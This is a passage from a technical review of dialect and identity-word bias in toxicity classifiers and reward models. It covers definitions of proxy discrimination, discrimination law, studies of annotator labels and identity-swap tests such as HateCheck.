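Most guard models and reward models are built on language models, which represent dialect differences very reliably. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families reasoning problems written in both SAE and AAE. Yang then trained a simple statistical classifier to identify a problem's dialect from each model's hidden state at the answer step, which is the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model at that point. Accuracy on problems held out from training ranged from 99.0% to 100.0%, compared with 50%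 for guessing.

One possible explanation was tokenization, the step that splits text into the chunks a model reads. "Building" may be a single chunk, while "buildin'" is split into several. Yang therefore made the models read one character at a time, but accuracy still ranged from 86.4% to 99.6%. The models' learned weights evidently preserve dialect information regardless of how the text is split.

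These were whole problems from one benchmark, and a short social media post might contain fewer signs of dialect. The result also concerns only the first bracket of the gap formula. A model can encode dialect without using it to score harm. Still, a developer who deletes one spelling from the training data should assume that the model can detect the dialect from other features.

### Rival definitions of proxy discrimination

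In *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), Tschantz observes that nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but people define it differently. Two terms from the paper, capacity and use, correspond to the two brackets of the formula. Capacity is how well a feature can recreate the protected attribute, and use is whether the feature affects the model's output. The main definitions of proxy discrimination differ in how they measure capacity and use, and in whether they require a connection between them.

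*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a proxy as an intermediate computation in the model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also changes the output. The computation and the person's group must each predict the other. If the computation only had to predict the group, almost any classifier would count as using a proxy, since a model's inputs taken together usually contain enough information to do that. In the paper's example, a bank lends only in two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, perhaps because both are suburban. An applicant's postcode predicts their race here, but whether they live in a suburb does not, so the bank isn't using a proxy.

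They measure the association between a computation $X$ and a protected attribute $Z$ as

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that a decision changes when the computation's value is swapped for the value from another randomly chosen case. For the marker that appears in 60% and 5% of texts, with equal groups, the association is about 0.17. The influence is about 0.035 if the marker itself causes the whole difference between the 10% and 2% flag rates. Whether this amounts to proxy use depends on thresholds that the analyst has to choose. A computation that recognised dialect with 99% accuracy would have an association of about 0.85 with dialect, though a lower one with race, because not all Black Americans write in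 AAE.

This definition can expose a bias that overall flag rates hide. A classifier that flagged more harmless AAE texts but missed more harmful ones could flag the same share of texts in each dialect, yet its dialect computation would still be detectable. But the analyst needs access to the model's internals, and Datta and colleagues built the method for simple models such as decision trees and logistic regression. They also acknowledge that many weak proxies can have a large combined influence and still escape detection. A dialect made up of many small features fits this description.

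Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what. A proxy is any variable that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst decides should not affect the output. A model avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy $P$ to a different value leaves the distribution of its output $R$ unchanged:

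$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

The flag rates of 10% and 2% don't show whether the marker fails this test, because texts with the marker may also contain other dialect features that the classifier reacts to. Comparing the classifier's results on the same texts with and without the marker would show whether the marker itself makes a difference.

Kilbertus and colleagues also show that leaving a proxy out of the inputs avoids proxy discrimination based on that proxy if it affects none of the other inputs. This guarantee is narrow because other markers in a text can still affect the score. It doesn't apply if the analyst treats the whole dialect as the proxy, since dialect affects many of the words in the text.

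In that case deletion can even get in the way. Say that $P$ records whether a text is in dialect, and that $X$ counts words the classifier associates with aggression. Writing in dialect raises that count by $\beta$ without making the text more aggressive. A classifier that sees only $X$ will overrate dialect texts. One that sees both can use the score

$$R = \lambda(X - \beta P)$$

which subtracts the dialect's effect and keeps the rest of the information in $X$. The difficulty is estimating $\beta$. If the writer's group also affects $X$ in other ways, simply comparing average counts in the two dialects gives the wrong answer.

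Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, a neutral practice that harms one group more is proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because it harms that group more. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, genetic variants that raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because it is a sign of family risk, so the model uses it as a proxy for genes. It probably isn't a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that already included everyone's race.

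This suggests testing a feature by adding the protected attribute to the model and seeing whether the feature stops being useful. Tschantz points out that the test can mislead when two features carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method, then splits the weight equally between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

Tschantz doesn't settle on a single definition or set a firm cut-off. The paper instead lists further relationships that strengthen the case for calling something proxy discrimination, such as the model having no access to the attribute itself, the final decisions differing between groups, and the proxy causing that difference. Capacity alone is too weak a condition, partly because it depends on the population. A feature could be uncorrelated with race across the world, strongly correlated in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated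 in Atlanta. A dialect marker's correlation with race could easily vary in this way on a platform with users in many countries.

### A dialect marker, an identity word and a slur

The definitions give different answers for three features that matter to harm classifiers.

| Feature and group | Datta and colleagues | Kilbertus and colleagues | Prince and Schwarcz | Tschantz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect marker, writer's group | Depends on the thresholds | Yes, if changing the marker changes the score | Yes, if the marker is useful only because it tracks the group | A strong case, with most of the relationships present |
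| Identity word, target group | Yes, but close to direct use | Hard to apply, since changing the word changes the group | Doesn't fit, since the word isn't neutral | High capacity and use, but little substitution |
| Slur used within the group it names, writer's group | Probably not, since the association is weak | Depends on whether the analyst labels it a proxy | No | Use and unequal outcomes, but little capacity |

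For the dialect marker, the result of Prince and Schwarcz's test depends on how the labels went wrong. In the earlier example, where annotators labelled 20% of one group's texts and 10% of the other's as harmful, the marker loses all its predictive power once the model has the group as an input, so the classifier counts as discriminating by proxy. But if annotators label texts as harmful because they dislike the marker itself, whichever group the writer belongs to, the marker also predicts the labels within each group. The classifier then passes the test, even though it has learned a prejudice against the dialect. The causal definition works better here because a paired test can check it without labels.

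An identity word such as "gay" names the target group rather than standing in for it. Changing "gay" to "straight" in "I am a gay man" changes both the word and the target group, so there is no separate proxy to test. The word is a much weaker sign of the writer's group than of the target group.

Naming a group and writing in its dialect can also affect a model in opposite ways. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 responses from two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man, but refusals fell almost to zero when the request was in AAE and didn't mention race. The study used only one short template for each dialect and measured chatbot refusals rather than classifier scores, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other prompts or to classifiers. Still, the results suggest that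 correcting a model's reaction to identity words may not change its reaction to dialect in the same way.

A weak association can still produce a large gap. Suppose that members of group A use a slur among themselves, and that it appears in 3% of the group's harmless texts and 0.1% of group B's. If the classifier flags 90% of harmless texts that contain the slur and 2% of the rest, the false positive rates are 4.6% for group A and 2.1% for group B. That gap is more than half the size of the one from the dialect marker, but the association is only about 0.01 by Datta and colleagues' measure, because most texts from either group don't contain the slur. A threshold high enough to exclude trivial correlations would probably exclude this one too.

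The slur isn't a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense either. It predicts harm because outsiders use it to attack people, and knowing the writer's group would make the slur more informative. The classifier makes this mistake because it lacks information about the writer, so removing every trace of the writer's group from the model would make the mistake harder to correct.

### When a correlated feature is legitimate evidence

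Some features that correlate with a group are also good evidence of what the model is meant to predict. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to accuse a doctor of racial proxy discrimination for using it to predict sickle cell anaemia. Similarly, death threats are evidence of harm even if one group's texts contain more of them. Almost any feature correlates with some group at least slightly, so Tschantz thinks a strict ban on proxies would rule out nearly all classification.

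Kilbertus and colleagues call such features resolving variables, meaning variables through which the protected attribute may acceptably affect the decision. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. If choice of department counts as a resolving variable, the overall gap shows no discrimination, but people who think the choice itself reflects unfair pressure may not accept it as one.

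Predicting the label isn't enough to make a feature legitimate. Tschantz quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich, who argue that an employer should have to show that a model's scores explain job performance, beyond merely correlating with it. The equivalent for a harm classifier is to explain why the feature makes a text harmful. A threat easily meets that standard, but a dropped "g" doesn't, however well it predicts the labels, because no sensible moderation policy treats it as a harm. An identity word is legitimate evidence when it is part of an attack, but it shouldn't raise the score of "I am a gay man".

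Data on groups, features and outcomes can't always show whether a predictor discriminates. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this by constructing two causal histories that produce identical data. In the first, the group affects a feature, which affects the outcome. In the second, the group affects the outcome directly, and both affect the feature. The best predictor relies on the same feature in both cases. If that feature is a resolving variable, the predictor is acceptable in the first history and discriminatory in the second. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the texts and labels were produced.

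### What discrimination law covers

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, and it generally requires intent or explicit use of the attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) notes that most scholars therefore assume a model avoids disparate treatment if the attribute is not an input, unless someone chose the other inputs to harm a group. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that harm one group more without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a company that required a high-school diploma for jobs where a diploma had little to do with competence.

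Disparate impact fits score gaps more closely, but it was never a strong remedy for learned proxies, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity. Barocas and Selbst (*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, 2016, quoted by Tschantz) saw good reason to believe that models predicting legitimate job-related traits would meet that standard. A claim based on dialect may face a further obstacle. Datta and colleagues point out that US law doesn't treat voluntary traits such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate highly with race, and a defendant could try to argue that spelling is voluntary too.

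Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. An executive order of April 2025, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) quotes in a policy statement, directs agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of statutes to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise such liability, according to *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings. The Justice Department's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The Transportation Department announced that month that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*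 (2026). The Education Department rescinded its own in July, according to ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The FTC followed on August 7, although it will still pursue disparate treatment in credit, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The statutes have not changed. Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, expressly includes disparate impact, and neither an agency nor the president can repeal it, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Workers and job applicants can still bring their own cases.

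These laws mostly don't apply to content moderation because they cover particular areas such as employment, credit and education. A person whose harmless post is removed because of its dialect therefore has no obvious claim under them. A job applicant would have a better case if an employer used the same classifier to screen candidates' posts. The FTC used to bring "unfair discrimination" claims under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a more general consumer protection law, but it now says that Section 5 contains no such cause of action.

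The law applies less readily to model training, because a reward model that scores AAE answers lower makes no decision about an identifiable person. Federal policy might discourage developers from correcting the scores. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the campaign group Free Press criticises an FTC policy as an attempt to police AI bias mitigation.

EU law defines direct discrimination more broadly. It requires no intent, and it includes decisions based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. A defendant usually can't justify direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant show both that a model contains such a criterion and that the model uses it to the claimant's disadvantage. A marker that appears in 60% of one group's texts and 5% of another's is far from inextricably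 linked to the group, so a claim about dialect would more likely be one of indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact, and a company can defend itself by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company defending a facial recognition system with unequal error rates as the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. A platform could make a similar argument for a harm classifier, and the claimant would then want evidence that a fairer classifier could protect users equally well.

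Legal coverage also depends on the protected characteristic. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers access to goods and services as well as work, while the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work and training. A speaker of a minority dialect would still have to show that the dialect is connected to racial or ethnic origin and that removing a post affects access to a service. A gay user would need to rely on national law if a classifier over-flagged their posts.

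## Studies of training labels and the people who supplied them

A harm classifier can acquire a score gap from its training data in two ways. The sample can be unbalanced, so that a harmless feature appears mostly in harmful texts, or the annotators can judge one group's texts more harshly than another's. Researchers can check for both without training a model. These checks can identify possible sources of bias but not their effect on a model, which may fail to learn a pattern in the data or may exaggerate it. Several research teams have therefore also trained classifiers on the labels they examined.

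### Identity words in toxic comments

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

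| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

Raters called 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample toxic. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is

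$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

so a model that knew only that a comment contained the word would be right to guess "toxic". For "bisexual" the same calculation gives 3%, but only about 40 comments contained that word, and a few more insults would have changed the figure a lot.

People on these pages often used "gay" as an insult, and the raters may have labelled those comments correctly, but the dataset had few harmless uses of the word. Dixon and colleagues blame this imbalance, together with the size of the dataset and their training method, for the high scores that their early model gave to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Toxic comments also tended to be short, and the model was sensitive to length, so a short, harmless sentence with an identity term resembled a toxic comment in both length and wording.

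### Dialect and toxicity labels

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for a similar pattern in dialect. They used two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first has 24,783 tweets, each marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has 99,996, each marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts don't usually state a user's race, so the team estimated each tweet's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in African American English (AAE).

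That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the first collection and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the second, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with the labels for hatred were much weaker, at −0.06 in the first collection and 0.14 in the second. The researchers removed the tweets containing each word in turn, and almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the "hateful" label, whose correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained the n-word spelled with an "-a", a form that Black speakers often use among themselves without hostility.

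These correlations mix the effects of sampling and labelling. The first collection contains tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, and annotators labelled 77% of them "offensive". Such a search can return an unrepresentative set of AAE tweets, so a correlation can't show that annotators misjudged any of them.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives better evidence about the labelling. They took 1,351 tweets from both collections and asked three separate groups of workers whether each tweet could be offensive to anyone. The first group, of 110, saw only the tweet. The second, of 143, also saw its estimated dialect, and the third, of 81, saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Every tweet got five answers from each group. For AAE tweets, "yes" made up 42.5% of the first group's answers, 33.1% of the second's and 30.1% of the third's. When asked whether these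 tweets offended them personally, the groups answered "yes" 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of the time, and only the third group differed significantly from the first on this question.

The tweets were the same in all three groups, so the difference most likely comes from what the workers knew. But some of it may come from workers following the instructions, which also told the second and third groups that certain words are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them, and that this made the dialect or race useful to know before labelling. Workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge, and about three-quarters of them were white. The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on context that annotators usually lack, but it can't establish that the lower figure is correct.

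Classifiers trained on the two collections wrongly flagged AAE tweets more often than tweets in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier labelled 46% of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive, the second classifier labelled 26% of those in AAE abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. These errors are measured against the annotators' labels, so they add to any bias in the labels themselves.

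The team then ran both classifiers on other tweets. The classifiers gave AAE tweets about twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive (38.7% against 18.5% for the first classifier, and 24.6% against 11.4% for the second). Among people who had reported their own race, tweets by Black users received about 1.5 times the probability given to tweets by white users. The paper's headline finding, that AAE tweets are up to two times more likely to be labelled offensive, is about these classifiers, not human annotators. It is evidence of bias only if ordinary tweets are about equally toxic in both dialects, which the researchers assume.

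### The same gap with different labellers

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five Twitter datasets, including versions of the two above. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using logistic regression on words and short phrases, and ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of Black Americans (Black-aligned) or white Americans (white-aligned), according to the same dialect model. The table shows the share of each group's tweets that the classifiers put in the main abusive classes.

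| Who labelled the training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's creators | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowd workers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| US crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| The dataset's creators | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
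| Crowd workers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The rate was significantly higher for Black-aligned tweets in nine of the eleven negative classes. The one significant result in the other direction was for racism in the first dataset, where both rates were 0.3% or less. This result is weak evidence because a single user wrote 99% of that dataset's racist tweets, and most of them attacked Muslims. The activists' labels are more informative. The dataset's creator had chosen activists for their expertise, but the classifier trained on their labels still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often.

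Vocabulary explains part of the gap. The n-word with an "-a" appeared fifteen times as often in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained it, most gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on US crowd workers' labels classified 58% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for the Black-aligned tweets. Other keywords could account for some of the remaining gap. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study can't separate false positives from real differences in content. It also can't show how much of the gap comes from the annotators and how much from keyword searches that over-sampled AAE.

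### Annotators' attitudes

Annotators can misjudge a text because they don't know its dialect or because they are prejudiced against the people who speak it. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested for prejudice directly. In the larger of its studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five were vulgar. The participants then answered questions about their beliefs, including items from an established scale of racist attitudes.

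Racist beliefs strongly predicted leniency towards the anti-Black posts, with correlations of −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness and −0.57 with ratings of racism. For the AAE posts, the correlation with ratings of racism was only 0.09, and there was no significant correlation with offensiveness. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of racism for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. The first result is much stronger, although summaries such as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tend to put the two side by side.

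In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English (AAE) as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the difference was largest for ratings of racism on posts containing the "-a" form of the n-word. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAE offensive fell just short of statistical significance.

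Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the annotators' race made no detectable difference to their ratings of AAE posts. In the larger study, white and Black participants' offensiveness ratings of these posts differed by a Cohen's d of 0.14 (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which was not statistically significant. Only about 80 of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (d = 0.30).

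These results suggest that screening out annotators with racist beliefs would help a classifier catch anti-Black posts but do little to reduce the over-flagging of AAE. Telling annotators about the dialect looks more promising for that. In a check the researchers describe as a pilot, Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference also just missed significance.

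### How far groups disagree

For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues recruited 828 Americans to label 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Most of the text was machine-generated. Three members of the target group and three outsiders judged how toxic each post would be to that group, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, particularly in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

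The 27.5% probably overstates the difference between groups, because two panels of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts. The direction of the disagreement is better evidence, but it too can depend on which posts are rated. Outsiders rated these posts about Black people more harshly than Black annotators did, whereas white participants in *Annotators with Attitudes* were slightly more lenient about anti-Black posts. That study used posts hand-picked for their racism, while annotators judged about half of the *ModelCitizens* posts about Black people to be toxic.

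In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied comments with polarized ratings, which cluster around two or more separate values. Gender explains the split if women's ratings form one cluster and men's another. To rule out chance, they compared such groups with random groups of the same size. Gender and race consistently helped to explain polarization across four datasets, and differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators.

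The researchers also found that disagreements can run in opposite directions. Women may rate one comment more harshly and men another, so pooling the comments hides the disagreement. In the two datasets with only five or six annotators per comment, some comments stayed polarized however the researchers grouped the annotators, so no trait those annotators shared could fully explain the split. The researchers estimate that reliably attributing a split to a shared trait takes up to 20 annotators per comment, while many datasets have three to five.

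### What preference data contain

A separate problem with reward models is that their training data seem to contain very little AAE. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) located public training data for 13 of the 17 reward models they studied. They sampled up to 30,000 examples from each dataset and scored them with the same dialect model as the Twitter studies. The datasets' average AAE scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for a set of human-written AAE texts.

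The figures fit a dataset with almost no AAE, but they can't give the exact share, and a score of 0.06 doesn't mean that 6% of the texts are in AAE. The SAE versions of those human-written texts scored 0.19, so the dialect model gives some probability of AAE to texts that contain none. The model was also trained on tweets, which differ from chatbot answers in many ways besides dialect.

Because of this scarcity, any dialect gap in reward models probably has a different cause from the gap in toxicity classifiers. Toxicity datasets contain many AAE tweets with negative labels. If preference datasets contain hardly any AAE answers, annotators had few chances to reject one, and the Bradley–Terry loss gave the model little direct information about how to compare the dialects. A preference for SAE would then have to come mostly from the underlying language model or from what the reward model learned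 on other pairs. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity partly explains why reward models predict preferences less accurately on AAE text, but they haven't tested this by adding AAE to the training data.

Mire and colleagues describe public information on the demographics of preference annotators as limited and name one notable exception, the PRISM dataset, which documents its participants in detail. When a language model supplied the labels, there are no annotator demographics to report. Annotators are better documented in toxicity research. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, lists several datasets that publish individual labels along with the annotators' age, gender and race. One of them also records religion, politics and sexual orientation.

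Datasets that document their annotators' race show that it can vary widely with the pool they are recruited from. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses two such datasets. One recruited its annotators to represent the US population, and 197 of the 262 (75%) were white. The other used volunteers from an online research platform, and only about 28% of those who gave their race were white.

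### Whose judgement defines an error

A classifier's false positive rate depends on whose labels count as the truth. Workers who knew nothing about the authors called 42.5% of AAE tweets offensive, while workers who saw the author's likely race called 30.1% offensive. A classifier that flags 42.5% of the tweets could match the first group's labels exactly and have no false positives. Judged by the second group's labels, the same classifier would wrongly flag at least 18% of the harmless tweets.

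Majority voting favours the largest group in the pool. Black participants made up 13% of the larger study in *Annotators with Attitudes*. If a researcher drew panels of five at random from such a pool, half would have no Black member, and fewer than 2% would have a Black majority.

Suvarna and colleagues instead treat the target group's labels as correct. By that standard, existing toxicity detectors, including OpenAI's moderation service, averaged only 63.6% accuracy. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to the writer's dialect in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a study of emotion detection. Three Black annotators who speak AAE judged the tweets with many AAE features, and the full group of twelve judged the rest. Among the tweets labeled free of anger, a popular emotion model detected anger in 60% of those with many AAE features and 25% of the others. The researchers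 call their labels "silver" rather than "gold" because three people can't represent a whole community.

The case for deferring to a group is strongest on questions about what its words mean. A speaker of African American English knows whether a phrase is an insult, and an outsider who disagrees may be mistaken. The case is weaker on how much offence a platform should tolerate, because members of a target group often disagree with each other and the rule has to apply to everyone.

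Another option is to write a detailed definition of toxicity and count any label that departs from it as an error. Many dataset creators have done this, but Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues point out that some of the resulting datasets are still biased against AAE. They suggest training models to predict the range of opinions, or the views of particular groups, instead of a single label. A platform that used such a model would still have to decide which opinions justify removing a post.

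Choosing better annotators can't settle every case. Davidson helped build one of the five Twitter datasets, and its annotators were free to label the "-a" form of the n-word as offensive. Critics objected that the word is too common among AAE speakers to count as offensive. Davidson and colleagues agree that a classifier shouldn't penalise Black users for the word, but they ask what the classifier should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. A Black user and a white user could post identical tweets, and a classifier that receives only the text has to give both the same score.

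## Experiments that swap the group named in a text

An identity-swap test is a paired test of how the group named in a text affects a classifier's score. Unlike a study of training labels, it measures the finished classifier directly, and it needs no access to the training data or the model's internals. The researcher writes a template with a blank, such as "[IDENTITY] people are just like everyone else", fills the blank with each group's name in turn, and compares the classifier's scores for the resulting sentences. Only the name changes, so any difference in score comes from the name. To call that difference an error, the researcher also has to assume that changing the name doesn't change how harmful the sentence is.

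### Templates and word swaps

Dixon and colleagues built their 77,000 test sentences this way. Half are harmless, such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything", and half are toxic, such as "I hate all [IDENTITY]". Without the toxic half, a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect result. They computed the false positive rate for each identity term $t$ and added up the distances from the overall rate:

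$$\sum_t |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

They did the same for false negatives. If the overall rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, the sum is 0.10. The sum tends to grow with the number of terms, so the measure is useful only for comparing models on the same list.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" too high. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay are more likely to have their comments deleted. If a site instead reviews every comment before publishing it, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments take longer to appear.

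Templates cover only the sentences that a researcher thought of. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, therefore also swapped identity words in real comments. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of versions of a comment $x$ with a different identity word. A classifier $f$ satisfies what they call counterfactual token fairness if no swap moves the score by more than a small tolerance:

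$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

The gap for one comment is the average change over its swaps:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|} \sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Garg and colleagues' baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. The score was 0.02 with "straight", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". The gap for the "gay" sentence is the average difference over those four swaps, (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. The same calculation for the "straight" sentence gives 0.42, although 0.02 is a sensible score for it. The gap shows that the model treats the groups unequally, but not which score is wrong. Scores can also be wrong when the gap is zero. Garg and colleagues trained another model with a placeholder in place of identity words, and it gave the "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and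 "Muslim" versions 0.61 each, so at a cut-off of 0.5 it would flag all four as toxic.

On short, harmless comments from an internet forum, the baseline's average gap was 0.14. On harmless template sentences it was 0.18.

### Swaps that change the right answer

Swapping the group named in a real comment sometimes changes whether the comment is toxic. Changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes a common insult, and changing "black power" to "white power" may make a harmless comment toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and a good classifier should score the two versions differently.

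They concentrated on harmless comments because they expected asymmetric pairs to be rarer there. Most swaps in a harmless comment produce another harmless comment, but many swaps in a toxic one remove the insult, because an attack that relies on a stereotype works only against the group with that stereotype. The baseline's gap was larger on toxic comments, at 0.24, but an unknown part of that gap is legitimate.

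Training a classifier to give a comment nearly the same score whichever group it names can leave people less protected. When Garg and colleagues did this, their model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual, meaning that swapping the group should change the score. The new model caught only 20 toxic comments that the baseline had missed, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual.

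*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes an automatic filter that keeps a swap only if the language model GPT-2 rates the new sentence as at least as probable as the original. The idea is that a stereotype becomes less probable when it names a group it isn't usually applied to. A later version, *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), improved token fairness and accuracy. The method deliberately uses GPT-2's biases to detect stereotypes. It would presumably also discard some valid swaps, because replacing a common group name with a rare one makes almost any sentence less probable.

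### HateCheck

Another way around the problem is to write sentences whose correct label is clear whichever group they name. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff of organisations that work on online hate and wrote 29 sets of test sentences. Eighteen sets contain different kinds of hate, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". The researchers produced most of the sentences from templates, which they filled in for seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each of the 3,901 sentences, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The researchers removed the rest, along with every sentence from the same templates, which left 3,728.

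They tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, an earlier language model, which they trained on the two Twitter collections that Sap, Card and colleagues had examined for dialect bias. The others were Perspective API and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classifier labeled correctly, for sentences that differ only in the group they name.

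| Target group | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
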